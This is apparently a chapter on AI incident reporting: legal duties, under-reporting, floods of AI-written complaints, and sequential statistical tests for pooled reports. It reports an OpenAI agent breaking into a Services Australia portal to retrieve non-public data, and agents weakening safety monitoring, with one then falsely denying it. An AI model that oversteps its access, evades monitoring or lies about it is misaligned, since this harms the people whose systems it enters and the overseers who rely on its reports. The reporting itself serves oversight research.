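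Confidentiality clauses in contracts may also deter customers from sending voluntary reports, though they do not normally cancel a legal duty to inform an authority. The United States addressed a similar problem in health record software with the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which bars developers of certified products from restricting what customers say about matters such as security and usability. A comparable rule for AI contracts would help most where customers have no duty to report.

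When a hospital uses a vendor's AI system, each may expect the other to report an incident. If each had an independent 60% chance of reporting, the authority would hear from at least one of them 84% of the time. If each relied on the other and its chance fell to 30%, the authority would hear only 51% of the time. The AI Act reduces this risk by requiring both to inform the authority.

### State laws in the United States

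California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
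- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The same state mechanism is open to the public, so a hospital or a patient's relative could use it. A report gives the date of the event, explains why it qualifies, describes it briefly and states whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. From January 2027 it must produce an anonymised summary of incidents every year.

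The death in the waiting room would probably not qualify, because it resulted from a poor ranking and the developer had not lost control of the model. Anyone can use California's public channel, but it covers very few of the incidents that ordinary people are likely to see.

From January 2027, New York's amended RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time.

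| Law | Trigger | Reporter | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027 for Annex III) | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Deployer | Provider, then importer or distributor and authority | Immediately | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Provider | National authority or AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | Set by member states; €15 million or 3% under the AI Office |
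| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Model developer | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer; the public may also report | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger | $1 million, for large developers |
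| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Large frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California has required AI-specific incident reports since January 2026, although *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* states that no jurisdiction outside the EU did as of May 2026. A developer that operates in several places will soon have to report some incidents more than once. In the California policy report, Bommasani and colleagues recommended consolidating reports to avoid "reporting fatigue".

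### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

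- **19 June, Australian time:** The breach occurred.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had documented it during a review of past training and evaluation runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirmed that its portal had a vulnerability.

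OpenAI noticed the breach first, about 54 days after it happened, and took another 29 days to email Services Australia. The agency began investigating only after it read the email. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

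Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short first report, like the one the AI Act allows, could have reached the agency weeks earlier.

OpenAI does not seem to have had a legal duty to notify the Australian government. Australia had no incident-reporting law for AI developers. Its data breach rules require the organisation that holds personal information to notify people, so any duty would have fallen on Services Australia, and only if the breach had exposed such information. SB 53 probably did not apply either, because the breach caused no death or injury and the public accounts do not suggest that the agent deceived OpenAI.

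Even if the breach had qualified under SB 53, OpenAI would have had until about 27 August to report it. New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed around 15 August. Both dates are well before 10 September, but neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. Under both laws, reports go to a state office, and the developer does not have to tell the victim.

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing old records after the July incident at Hugging Face. The complaint published by Platkin LLP alleges that several AI companies went on to investigate dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events. Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June.

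On 20 October, OpenAI described two further cases that come closer to California's definition. According to ABC News, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. SB 53 requires a report of such deception only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first, so a regulator may never see the borderline cases.

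Australia responded with a government taskforce and a rapid review by its agencies, and the government plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. For now, a developer in OpenAI's position would have no AI-specific duty to notify the agency its system had entered.

### Choosing what to report and who must report it

Bommasani and colleagues reduce the design of an adverse event reporting system to four questions:

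1. Which events should people report?
2. What information should a report contain?
3. Who must report, and who may?
4. Who receives the individual reports or the combined statistics?

They recommend starting with a small, tightly defined set of harms, because broad criteria can bury important reports among trivial ones. Such a set can still reveal dangers nobody predicted if the rule defines an event by its result and leaves the cause open. A duty to report every death linked to an AI system, for example, would cover deaths from failures that no regulator had imagined. But it would miss the Medicare breach, which was serious mainly because of what a similar agent might do next time.

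In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) propose requiring developers to report a narrow set of severe events and letting anyone, including developers, report lesser harms voluntarily. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had also proposed a mixed system in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, with reports going to an independent outside body.

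Gailmard and colleagues base their proposal on incentives. A vague or very broad duty to report encourages companies to submit superficial reports, or so many that officials can't find the important ones. Under a purely voluntary system, companies don't report incidents that would embarrass them. Of the 11 existing reporting systems they compared in health, transport and digital safety, three combine mandatory and voluntary reports, three are mandatory for the groups they cover, and five are wholly or mainly voluntary. The comparison shows that mixed systems are workable, but not how well one would work for AI.

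Their plan puts the mandatory duty on core AI developers, who know most about how their systems behave. In the triage case, however, the hospital knows the crucial fact, that a patient died. The US Food and Drug Administration already requires both manufacturers and device user facilities, such as hospitals, to report certain problems with medical devices. That precedent supports the AI Act's approach of giving business customers their own reporting duty, at least for deaths and serious injuries.

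Mandatory deadlines that start only when a company discovers an incident can also discourage companies from looking carefully, since those that find fewer incidents have fewer to report. Article 72 partly corrects this by requiring providers to monitor their systems. Legal protection for prompt reports could help as well. NASA's aviation scheme, for example, offers people who report their own mistakes some immunity from enforcement.

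Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers might be exempted from mandatory reporting if they do enough testing before release and publish a summary. This seems unwise, because incident reports are most useful for finding failures that testing missed. Exempting developers from routine paperwork would be safer than exempting them from reporting deaths.

Gailmard and colleagues propose sending reports through existing systems where possible. Reports of failures in AI medical devices would go to the Food and Drug Administration, and those in aviation would go to NASA's reporting scheme. Hospital staff would not have to learn a new procedure, and the agency receiving a report would understand the setting where the failure happened. A central AI office could help agencies share what they learn.

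Any recipient of incident reports needs enough staff to read them. One estimate in the California report puts the cost of administering and reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports in the billions of dollars over ten years, though the authors expect the benefits to be larger. By comparison, the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024.

Voluntary reports need a different kind of support. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that there has been little work on helping people without technical knowledge to report incidents. A nurse may know that the software ranked a patient too low but not which model it uses or when the vendor last updated it. The hospital could fill in those details automatically from its records, so the nurse would only need to describe what happened to the patient.

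## Who reports, who stays silent, and how false reports get in

A nurse who sees triage software rank a patient too low may never report it, even if the form is short. She may blame the delay on a busy night or doubt that anyone will read her report. Someone with no real grievance can use a chatbot to write a plausible ten-page complaint in a minute. The reports a channel receives can therefore be a poor guide to how much harm a system does.

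### Six conditions for a report

People harmed by an AI system will report the harm only if they notice that something has gone wrong and attribute it to the system. They also have to know of a channel that accepts such reports, think reporting is worth the effort, and feel safe doing it.

The table compares two systems that each harm 10,000 people. All the figures are invented, and each percentage applies only to the people who met the conditions above it.

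| Condition | Hiring tool | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed by the system | 10,000 people | 10,000 people |
| Notice that something went wrong | 90% | 50% |
| Attribute it to the system | 2% | 60% |
| Know a channel | 20% | 40% |
| Think it worth the effort | 30% | 30% |
| Feel safe | 70% | 90% |
| Reports | about 8 | about 324 |

Going by the number of reports, the chatbot would look about 40 times as harmful as the hiring tool. Advertising the hiring channel so that twice as many applicants knew about it would add only about eight reports. But if employers told applicants about the software, and half of those who noticed a problem then suspected the software, the total would be about 190 reports. New York City received two complaints about hiring tools in two years, which would be unsurprising if so few applicants suspect the software.

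### What stops people from reporting

Many people may not notice failures, or may look for the wrong ones. In the survey behind *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most users of generative AI recalled a good experience with it but no bad one, though many of them may not have had a bad one. For some of the survey's scenarios, the risks that people named most often did not overlap with the harms that had occurred.

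A company can also dispute what caused a harm. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a study of AI companion apps, a few users tried to report harmful experiences and were deflected, blamed or ignored. One described forums where a lead developer told people they must have said something the AI "picked up on". That user moved to another platform. The developer lost a source of information about the fault, and anyone reading the forum learned that they might be blamed if they reported a problem.

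It can be hard for users to find where to report a problem. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features, and eight had no way to give feedback on those features. Where a form listed types of problems, it always included the quality of the answer, but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content. Some products put those options in a submenu or a separate reporting process. The products were free and many came from large companies, so smaller companies may well do worse.

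The researchers, who worked with eBay, also tested a prototype on 13 eBay users. Some of those who had to report a serious harm skipped the thumbs-down icon because they thought it was a vote, and looked for something more official. Others doubted that product teams would read their comments. The test was too small and narrow to show how common these reactions are, but it shows how a company could receive thousands of ratings and miss the serious complaints.

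Doubt about the outcome also affects people who know how to complain. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a civil society worker who studied a city's public description of one of its algorithms and could not tell how staff would handle a complaint, or whether filing one was worthwhile. According to the algorithm's documentation, nobody tracked error metrics, so the city may have dealt with each complaint separately and never looked for a pattern.

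Fear of retaliation can also deter people from reporting at work. The AI company Writer surveyed 2,400 executives and employees in the UK, according to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*. Among employees, 28% had seen an AI tool produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased, and three in ten did not feel safe reporting such behaviour internally because they feared retaliation. Yet 90% of executives believed that staff were comfortable raising concerns. The figures come from a company that sells AI software, and they don't show how many of the people who saw a harmful output reported it. Still, executives who think staff feel safe reporting have little reason to set up an anonymous channel.

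Companies often know the most about why a system failed, but they have their own reason to stay silent. Anyone who sues for damages has to establish a harm, and an incident record documents one. The AI Incident Database gives this as a reason why companies have not shared incidents as its organisers had hoped.

### Measuring silence with duplicate reports

Nobody can count unreported harms directly. If one neighbourhood reports half as many fallen branches as another, it may have fewer fallen branches, or its residents may be less likely to report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) separates the two explanations using repeat reports. Once a first report establishes that a branch is down, the rate at which other people report it shows how readily residents report.

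Suppose a neighbourhood has ten fallen branches, and each lies there for ten days after it is first reported. Over those 100 days combined, residents send 20 further reports, or 0.2 per branch per day. If reports arrive at random at a constant rate, the average time between a branch falling and its first report is 1/0.2, or five days. A second neighbourhood also has ten reported branches that lie there for ten days each, but residents send only five further reports. The rate there is 0.05 per branch per day and the average wait is 20 days, a difference that a count of reported branches would not show.

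The same model gives the chance that a problem is never recorded. If the wind clears a branch after ten days, the chance that nobody has reported it by then is about 14% in the first neighbourhood (e^−2) and 61% in the second (e^−0.5).

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York street trees from 2017 to 2020. They removed repeat reports by the same caller and adjusted for the type of problem, the condition and size of the tree, and the risk that inspectors assigned. They estimated that a typical hazardous tree went unreported for an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a less urgent problem with roots or pavements, the estimates were 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Reporting rates differed by up to a factor of three between neighbourhoods.

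Areas with higher incomes, more college graduates and a larger white population tended to report faster, and differences in population density did not explain this. A city that answers requests in the order they arrive would therefore serve those areas sooner, even if its staff treated every request alike. Data from Chicago also showed large differences between neighbourhoods, although some of the demographic links were not the same. The researchers checked the method using storms, because they knew roughly when the trees had fallen.

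The method transfers only partly to AI. It needs several people to encounter the same problem and report it independently, which suits potholes but not private events such as food poisoning. In AI, a rejected job application is similarly private, while a chatbot flaw that thousands of users encounter is more like a pothole. Liu and colleagues also suggest using the method for software bugs. But when users report a flaw after reading about it on social media, their reports are not independent, so a developer using this method would overestimate how readily people report. The New York results are good evidence that reporting can be very uneven even when the problem is visible from the street and a call to the city is free, but they can't provide a correction factor for AI complaints.

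### Too many reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data that a small team maintains, and it used to pay for reports of security holes. During 2025 people sent the team more and more worthless reports that they had written with AI. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, added a question about AI use to the form, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. Banning offenders also failed, because they could open a new account the next day. The project ended its bounty on 1 February 2026.

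Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk had gone by April. About 15–16% of reports now described a real vulnerability, equal to or slightly above the 2024 rate, and many others identified ordinary bugs. Nearly all the reporters still used AI. Ending the payments probably helped, because people could no longer hope to be paid for a weak report, but AI tools also improved during the same months, so the case doesn't prove that bounties cause junk.

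The reports got better, but the team was also receiving about twice as many as in 2025, and by May more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026). At a confirmation rate of 15%, maintainers have to read six or seven reports to find one vulnerability, and they can't dismiss a long, detailed report at a glance. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

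The team refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *What the bliss taught us* that this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though it was too early to tell whether attackers had gained anything. The team feared a flood of reports when it reopened, but received only seven in the first week, one of which was a real, low-severity vulnerability (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 8 August 2026). A volunteer project can take a month off, but a regulator that closed its complaint form for that long would leave people with nowhere to report a continuing harm.

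### Floods at complaint bodies

False or unhelpful reports can come from people who misunderstand what happened, hold a grudge or join a campaign. A vendor could also file complaints about a rival's product, especially if a regulator published the totals. Dai and colleagues warn of "review bombing", in which a crowd submits hostile reviews together. But a person's motive doesn't reliably show whether their report is true. Some of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study held grudges, and their information could still be correct.

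People can also submit machine-written complaints in good faith. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which officials or credible outsiders linked a surge in demand to AI. Ten involved regulatory complaints and reporting. Most of the 84 involved ordinary people acting in good faith, while a few were organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to voter registrations. The collection can't show how much of any surge AI caused, since demand also depends on policy and the economy.

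The European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU institutions, dealt with 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% from 2,264. It attributed part of the rise to AI tools that suggest the office to people looking for help (European Ombudsman, 2026). Chatbots also make complaints easier to write, and Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) notes that they help vulnerable people put a complaint into words.

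The extra work falls on the staff who check the results. *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* (Harris, 2026) reports that in a small sample of cases at the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, AI seemed to have written or heavily shaped up to a third of the replies to the service's initial assessments. Some cited invented laws. In the most extreme cases, paid representatives answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages. AI had mainly changed how people complained, since complaints about financial firms' own use of AI remained rare.

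Australia has seen similar pressure. Its financial complaints authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23% in a year, according to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system*. The country's workplace tribunal estimated that its workload had grown by 70% in three years, partly because of AI-assisted claims, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload…*. *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape*, from the UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, lists strained public services and easier access to complaint schemes alongside AI as causes of such growth.

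The sharpest dispute is over complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which received about 150,000 about credit reports in 2019 and more than five million in 2025. The CFPB blames the increase on credit repair companies that use the portal as a business tool, social media influencers, AI tools that act for consumers, and firms that dispute accurate information to raise credit scores. It has concluded that it can't rely on the data to show what consumers actually experience.

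The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, disagrees and argues that the volume reflects widespread errors in credit reports, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026). The CFPB's own figures offer some support for this. The three main credit reporting companies closed more than 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024, and reported more updates and deletions of inaccurate entries. But companies had used the "relief" category inconsistently, so the number of errors remains uncertain. Both sides are probably partly right, and the total alone doesn't show how much of the increase is abuse.

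### Whom each remedy shuts out

Every filter that stops false reports also stops some true ones.

| Remedy | What it limits | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Many reports under false names | Frightened insiders, people without a phone or documents |
| Fees or deposits | Bulk filing | Poor people, people unsure of their case |
| A cap on reports per person | Floods from one account | Unions and charities that file for many people |
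| Reputation scores | Repeated junk from one account | First-time reporters |
| Evidence requirements | Vague or invented claims | People who can't see inside the system |
| Complaining to the company first | Avoidable work for the regulator | People who fear the company or have given up on it |
| Automated sorting | Duplicates and obvious junk | People with unusual problems or an unusual way of writing |

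The CFPB has adopted several of these checks. It now verifies an email address and a mobile phone number for online accounts, and tells people to dispute an error with the credit reporting company first. In February 2026 it also added three pages that users must click through (Bloomberg Government, *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database*, 2026). Consumer advocates expect fewer complaints as a result. A fall in the total would not show that the checks had worked, because honest people may give up sooner than a company whose business is filing complaints.

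Deposits have the same weakness. If a channel took a $20 deposit and returned it only for confirmed reports, the average reporter would lose $17 per report at curl's confirmation rate of 15%. That would make filing 500 weak reports unprofitable, but it would also deter a rejected job applicant with a reasonable suspicion and no proof. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had already responded to 14 of the 84 surges they studied by making services harder to use. Such measures are quick to introduce, but they most burden poorer people and those with weak digital skills.

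Judging reports by the reporter's track record works better for security researchers, who file often, than for people affected by a decision, who may complain only once. Evidence requirements suit people who can repeat a test, but a rejected job applicant can't rerun the hiring model.

Automated sorting may be the gentlest option for reporters because it doesn't burden them, but that depends on what the software flags as suspicious. Western Australia's guidance lists very formal language and repeated phrases as signs of AI writing. Software that rejected complaints on those grounds would exclude people who used AI because they struggle to write. Harris warns that financial firms' automated systems might filter out complex cases or miss signs of vulnerability.

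Human reviewers can make a similar mistake. *WeAudit* (2025) tested a system in which users reported harmful AI outputs and other people checked the reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers could understand why the reporter found an output harmful. In a few cases, most checkers could not, although every member of the research team could. A majority vote would have rejected those reports, and reports of harms that only one community recognises are especially likely to be rejected this way.

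*WeAudit* also points to a remedy that excludes fewer people. Its form included questions about why an output was harmful and to whom, and 31 of 45 users found that this structure helped them express their thoughts and understand the harm. Specific questions like these make vague complaints more useful without requiring proof. A channel can then reserve identity checks and document requests for reports that could lead to a payment or a penalty.

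### Anonymity and verification

Anonymity brings in people who would otherwise stay silent from fear, but it also lets one person pose as 50. Identity checks prevent this but bring back the fear. Confidentiality is a compromise in which the channel's staff know the reporter's name but keep it from the company. The reporter then has to trust the staff and the channel's security.

A two-way anonymous inbox, like the one at the EU's AI Office, lets investigators test a report without learning who sent it. Suppose an authority receives 200 anonymous reports, of which 20 are genuine. It asks each sender a question an insider could easily answer, such as which team ran a test and what happened afterwards. If 18 of the 20 genuine reporters and 18 of the other 180 senders answer convincingly, half of the reports with convincing answers are genuine, up from one in ten of the original reports.

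The authority would lose two genuine reporters who grew nervous or never checked the inbox. It would also have to conduct 200 exchanges, which at two hours each would occupy three full-time staff, the number AIWI reported at the AI Office, for more than three weeks. Because a chatbot can invent a plausible answer, the authority has to ask for details it can check, but checking them with the company may reveal who knew them.

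Anonymity weakens some kinds of evidence more than others. An authority that can authenticate a leaked test result may not need the name of the engineer who sent it, but the weight of 50 anonymous complaints about a chatbot's advice depends on whether they came from 50 people. An authority could therefore accept documents from anyone, and confirm that reporters are separate people only when it intends to count them.

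## Combining many reports into statistical evidence

Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage to a Black applicant whose debts are low for her income. She suspects discrimination, but the bank may have refused her because of her short time in her job or the value of the house. Or its lending software may make the same mistake with applicants of every race. Her complaint describes only one decision, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

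Now suppose 1,000 refused applicants complain, and 200 of them belong to a group that makes up 10% of the bank's applicants. If applicants from every group were equally likely to complain, about 100 complaints would come from this group, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 20. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the 200. Either the bank wrongly refuses the group more often, or its members complain more readily. Collecting more complaints would not show which is true, because both would produce the same pattern.

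### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues use the term *aggregated individual reporting* for a channel designed to find such patterns. It has three parts:

1. People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it.
2. The administrator combines the reports over time to evaluate the system.
3. Certain findings lead the administrator to act, for example by opening an investigation or preparing a lawsuit.

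Most existing channels lack at least one of these. A bug bounty deals with one flaw at a time. The AI Incident Database covers news about any AI system, so its totals don't describe any particular system. Anthropic's Clio analyses a single system, but it groups conversations of every kind, including those that nobody found harmful. Dai and colleagues knew of no public channel for AI in mainstream use that had all three parts.

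They also make the political argument that most work on "democratic" AI asks the public to help shape a system before its release, whereas citizens of a democracy can also withdraw their consent later. The comparison is limited because a company can ignore its users' reports, and users cannot vote it out.

The closest working model is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two federal health agencies jointly run. Patients can report any illness after a vaccination, and manufacturers and health professionals must report some. One report rarely shows whether the vaccine caused the illness, so the agencies look for vaccines whose reports mention a particular illness unusually often, and then investigate.

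Undark's *How the U.S. Government Monitors Vaccine Safety* (2025) explains that VAERS reports alone can't establish a cause. In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, the top vaccine regulator at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), emailed staff that the agency had linked COVID-19 vaccines to the deaths of a small number of children, and that a team had analysed individual VAERS reports of deaths. The email, which was leaked, gave few specifics, so outsiders had little basis for judging the conclusion. A statistical rule that an agency publishes in advance is easier to check, though it applies to a narrower question.

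### Shares of people and shares of reports

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a rule of this kind. It compares two numbers for each group:

- *p* is the group's share of the affected population, such as its share of everyone who applied to the bank for a loan.
- *q* is the group's share of reports in the long run.

The administrator chooses a number β (beta) of at least 1 and tests whether *q*, a group's long-run share of reports, is greater than β × *p*, where *p* is the group's share of applicants. If the group makes up 10% of applicants and β is 1.5, this means testing whether it files more than 15% of reports in the long run. The administrator sees only the reports received so far, so the test checks whether they are strong enough evidence that *q* exceeds β × *p*.

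To file a report, a person only has to say which groups they belong to. Groups can overlap, so the administrator can test women, people under 25, and women under 25 at the same time. Groups also don't have to be demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest that a drug regulator could compare batches of a medicine to find a badly made one. A chatbot's developer could compare languages or model versions in the same way, if its reporting form recorded them.

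### From over-representation to harm

A group can file more than its share of reports without suffering more harm than others. To draw a conclusion about harm, the administrator has to assume something about how readily people report.

The group's *relative risk* is its rate of harm divided by the rate in the whole affected population. A relative risk of 2 means the system harms members of the group twice as often as the average person. The *report-to-harm ratio* is the number of reports divided by the number of harms. Mistaken reports are included, so the ratio is high both for a group that reports most of its harms and for one that files many mistaken reports.

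Suppose the group's report-to-harm ratio is at most *b* times the average. The proof that its relative risk is then at least β/*b* takes three steps:

1. The group's share of reports divided by its share of people equals its reports per person divided by everyone's reports per person. In symbols, *q*/*p* = (group's reports per person) / (overall reports per person).
2. Reports per person equal harms per person multiplied by reports per harm. This holds for the group and for the whole population, so *q*/*p* = (relative risk) × (group's report-to-harm ratio / average ratio).
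3. The last factor is at most *b*, so the relative risk is at least (*q*/*p*)/*b*. If *q*/*p* is greater than β, the relative risk is greater than β/*b*.

Suppose an alarm shows that a group files more than 1.5 times its share of reports. If its members file at most 1.2 times as many reports per harm as average, their relative risk is at least 1.25. But if they might file twice as many, the minimum falls to 0.75, so the system may be harming them less often than it harms other people.

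The reports alone are not enough to determine *b*. Reporting rates can vary widely even for visible problems. For problems with New York's street trees, they differed by up to a factor of three between neighbourhoods. If members of a group might be three times as likely as the average person to report a harm, only an alarm with β above 3 would show that the group suffers more harm.

The test can just as easily miss a real disparity. If a system harms a group twice as often as average but the group's members are half as likely to report harm, their share of reports will match their share of the population, and the test will not flag the disparity. An administrator should therefore not tell a group that the test shows the system isn't harming them disproportionately.

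### Checking after every report

An administrator who wants to find harm early will check the figures whenever a report arrives, but ordinary significance tests aren't designed for repeated checks. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is run once, and each further check raises that chance. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, which deals with clinical trials, puts the risk at 8% after two checks, 14% after five, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100. With unlimited checks, a false alarm is certain. A simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, produced false positives in 37.6% of studies with 100 checks.

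Dai and colleagues use a *sequential* test, which limits the risk of a false alarm however often the administrator checks the data. Their preferred version works like a gambler who starts with $1 and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from the group. If the group's share of reports is no more than β × *p*, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's money will not grow on average. If the gambler becomes rich, the group's share is probably higher than β × *p*.

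After each report, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(*x* − β*p*)

where *x* is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it did not. The bet λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and the gambler must choose it before seeing the report. The test keeps the logarithm of the money as a score:

new score = old score + ln(1 + λ(*x* − β*p*))

Statisticians call the gambler's money an *e-value*, and the textbook *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2024) covers such measures. The alarm threshold comes from Ville's inequality. If the bets are fair or unfavourable, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching $290. If the administrator tests 29 groups and raises an alarm for any group whose gambler reaches $290, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 29/290, or 10%. In general, the threshold for the score is ln(number of groups/α), where α (alpha) is the acceptable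 risk of any false alarm. With 29 groups and α = 0.1, it is ln(290), or about 5.67.

If one of those groups makes up 10% of users, β is 1.5 and the bet is fixed at 1, then β × *p* is 0.15. Each report from the group adds ln(1.85), or 0.615, to the group's score, and any other report subtracts 0.163. If the group files 40% of reports, the average gain per report is 0.4 × 0.615 − 0.6 × 0.163, or about 0.148. The score therefore reaches 5.67 after about 38 reports on average, about 15 of them from the group.

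If the group filed exactly 15% of reports, the gambler's money would on average be multiplied by 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1, so the game would be fair, as the proof requires.

The waiting time depends much more on the group's size and the strength of the pattern than on the number of groups. The figures below use the same β and α.

| Situation | Bet | Reports before an alarm, on average |
|---|---|---|
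| 10% of users file 40% of reports, 29 groups tested | 1 | about 38 |
| The same, but only one group tested | 1 | about 16 |
| The same, but 115 groups tested | 1 | about 47 |
| 1% of users file 4% of reports, 29 groups tested | 1 | about 440 |
| 10% of users file 20% of reports, 29 groups tested | 0.39 | about 630 |

Testing 115 groups instead of 29 requires only nine more reports, so an administrator has little reason to leave a group out. But a small minority has to wait more than ten times as long as a larger group with the same fourfold over-representation.

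The last row also shows why a fixed bet is a poor choice. With a bet of 1, the score of a group that filed 20% of reports would drift down, even though its share was above the 15% limit. A bet of 0.39 works best for that group, but the administrator cannot know this beforehand. Dai and colleagues adjust the bet after every report, raising it after reports from the group and lowering it after others, using a rule from research on choosing investments.

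They also tested a simpler method that counts each group's reports and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a limit. The limit allows for repeated checks but is stricter, so the group that files 40% of reports would need about 82 to trigger an alarm instead of 38. A third version uses a lower limit and is usually the fastest, but its false-alarm guarantee strictly holds only for very large numbers of reports.

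Any test that permits constant checking gives up some statistical power. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that, for a sample size fixed in advance, such a test can't beat the best test designed for that size. A nonprofit that plans to collect 1,000 complaints and analyse them once would do better with an ordinary test, but a permanent complaint channel has no fixed sample size to plan around.

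### Heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccines

The researchers first tried the method on a problem with a known answer. COVID-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among young men. Doctors published individual cases in early 2021, but only later database analyses confirmed that young men were most affected.

Dai and colleagues ran the tests on VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, in the order the reports arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by sex and age and estimated each group's share of vaccinated people from government data. With β = 2 and α = 0.1, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. It flagged males aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May, two days before the FDA authorised a vaccine for children aged 12 to 15.

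A stricter test would have delayed detection only slightly. With β = 3, the betting test flagged the young men after 80 reports, on 5 April. With β = 2, the simple counting method flagged them after 69 reports and its faster version after 34.

By June 2021 there had been about 1,226 US reports of myocarditis, according to *COVID-19 Vaccination and the Rate of Immune and Autoimmune Adverse Events*, a review of the medical literature. The betting test had needed about 5% as many. The test also seems to have identified the right people, since the review estimates 40.6 cases per million second doses among males aged 12 to 29, compared with 2.4 among males over 30.

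The order of the reports made some difference. When the researchers shuffled them 100 times, the betting test had flagged some group by the hundredth report in about 80 of the shuffles. More importantly, the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis. In practice, published patient accounts might have suggested it. An agency could also have watched 100 illnesses at once, but that would have raised the threshold from 5.67 to about 10.3, so an alarm would have needed about 80% more reports if evidence had built up at the same rate.

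Dai and colleagues chose β = 2 on the assumption that no group would file mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate of all reporting. Under that assumption, an alarm proves only that some members of the group really had myocarditis after vaccination. It doesn't show that the vaccine caused the illness, how common the illness was, or whether the vaccine's benefits outweighed it. The literature review estimates that a million vaccinations of males aged 12 to 29 could prevent 560 hospital admissions and six deaths from COVID-19. An early alarm would have been a good reason to investigate and to warn doctors, but not enough to withdraw the vaccine.

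### Simulated complaints about refused mortgages

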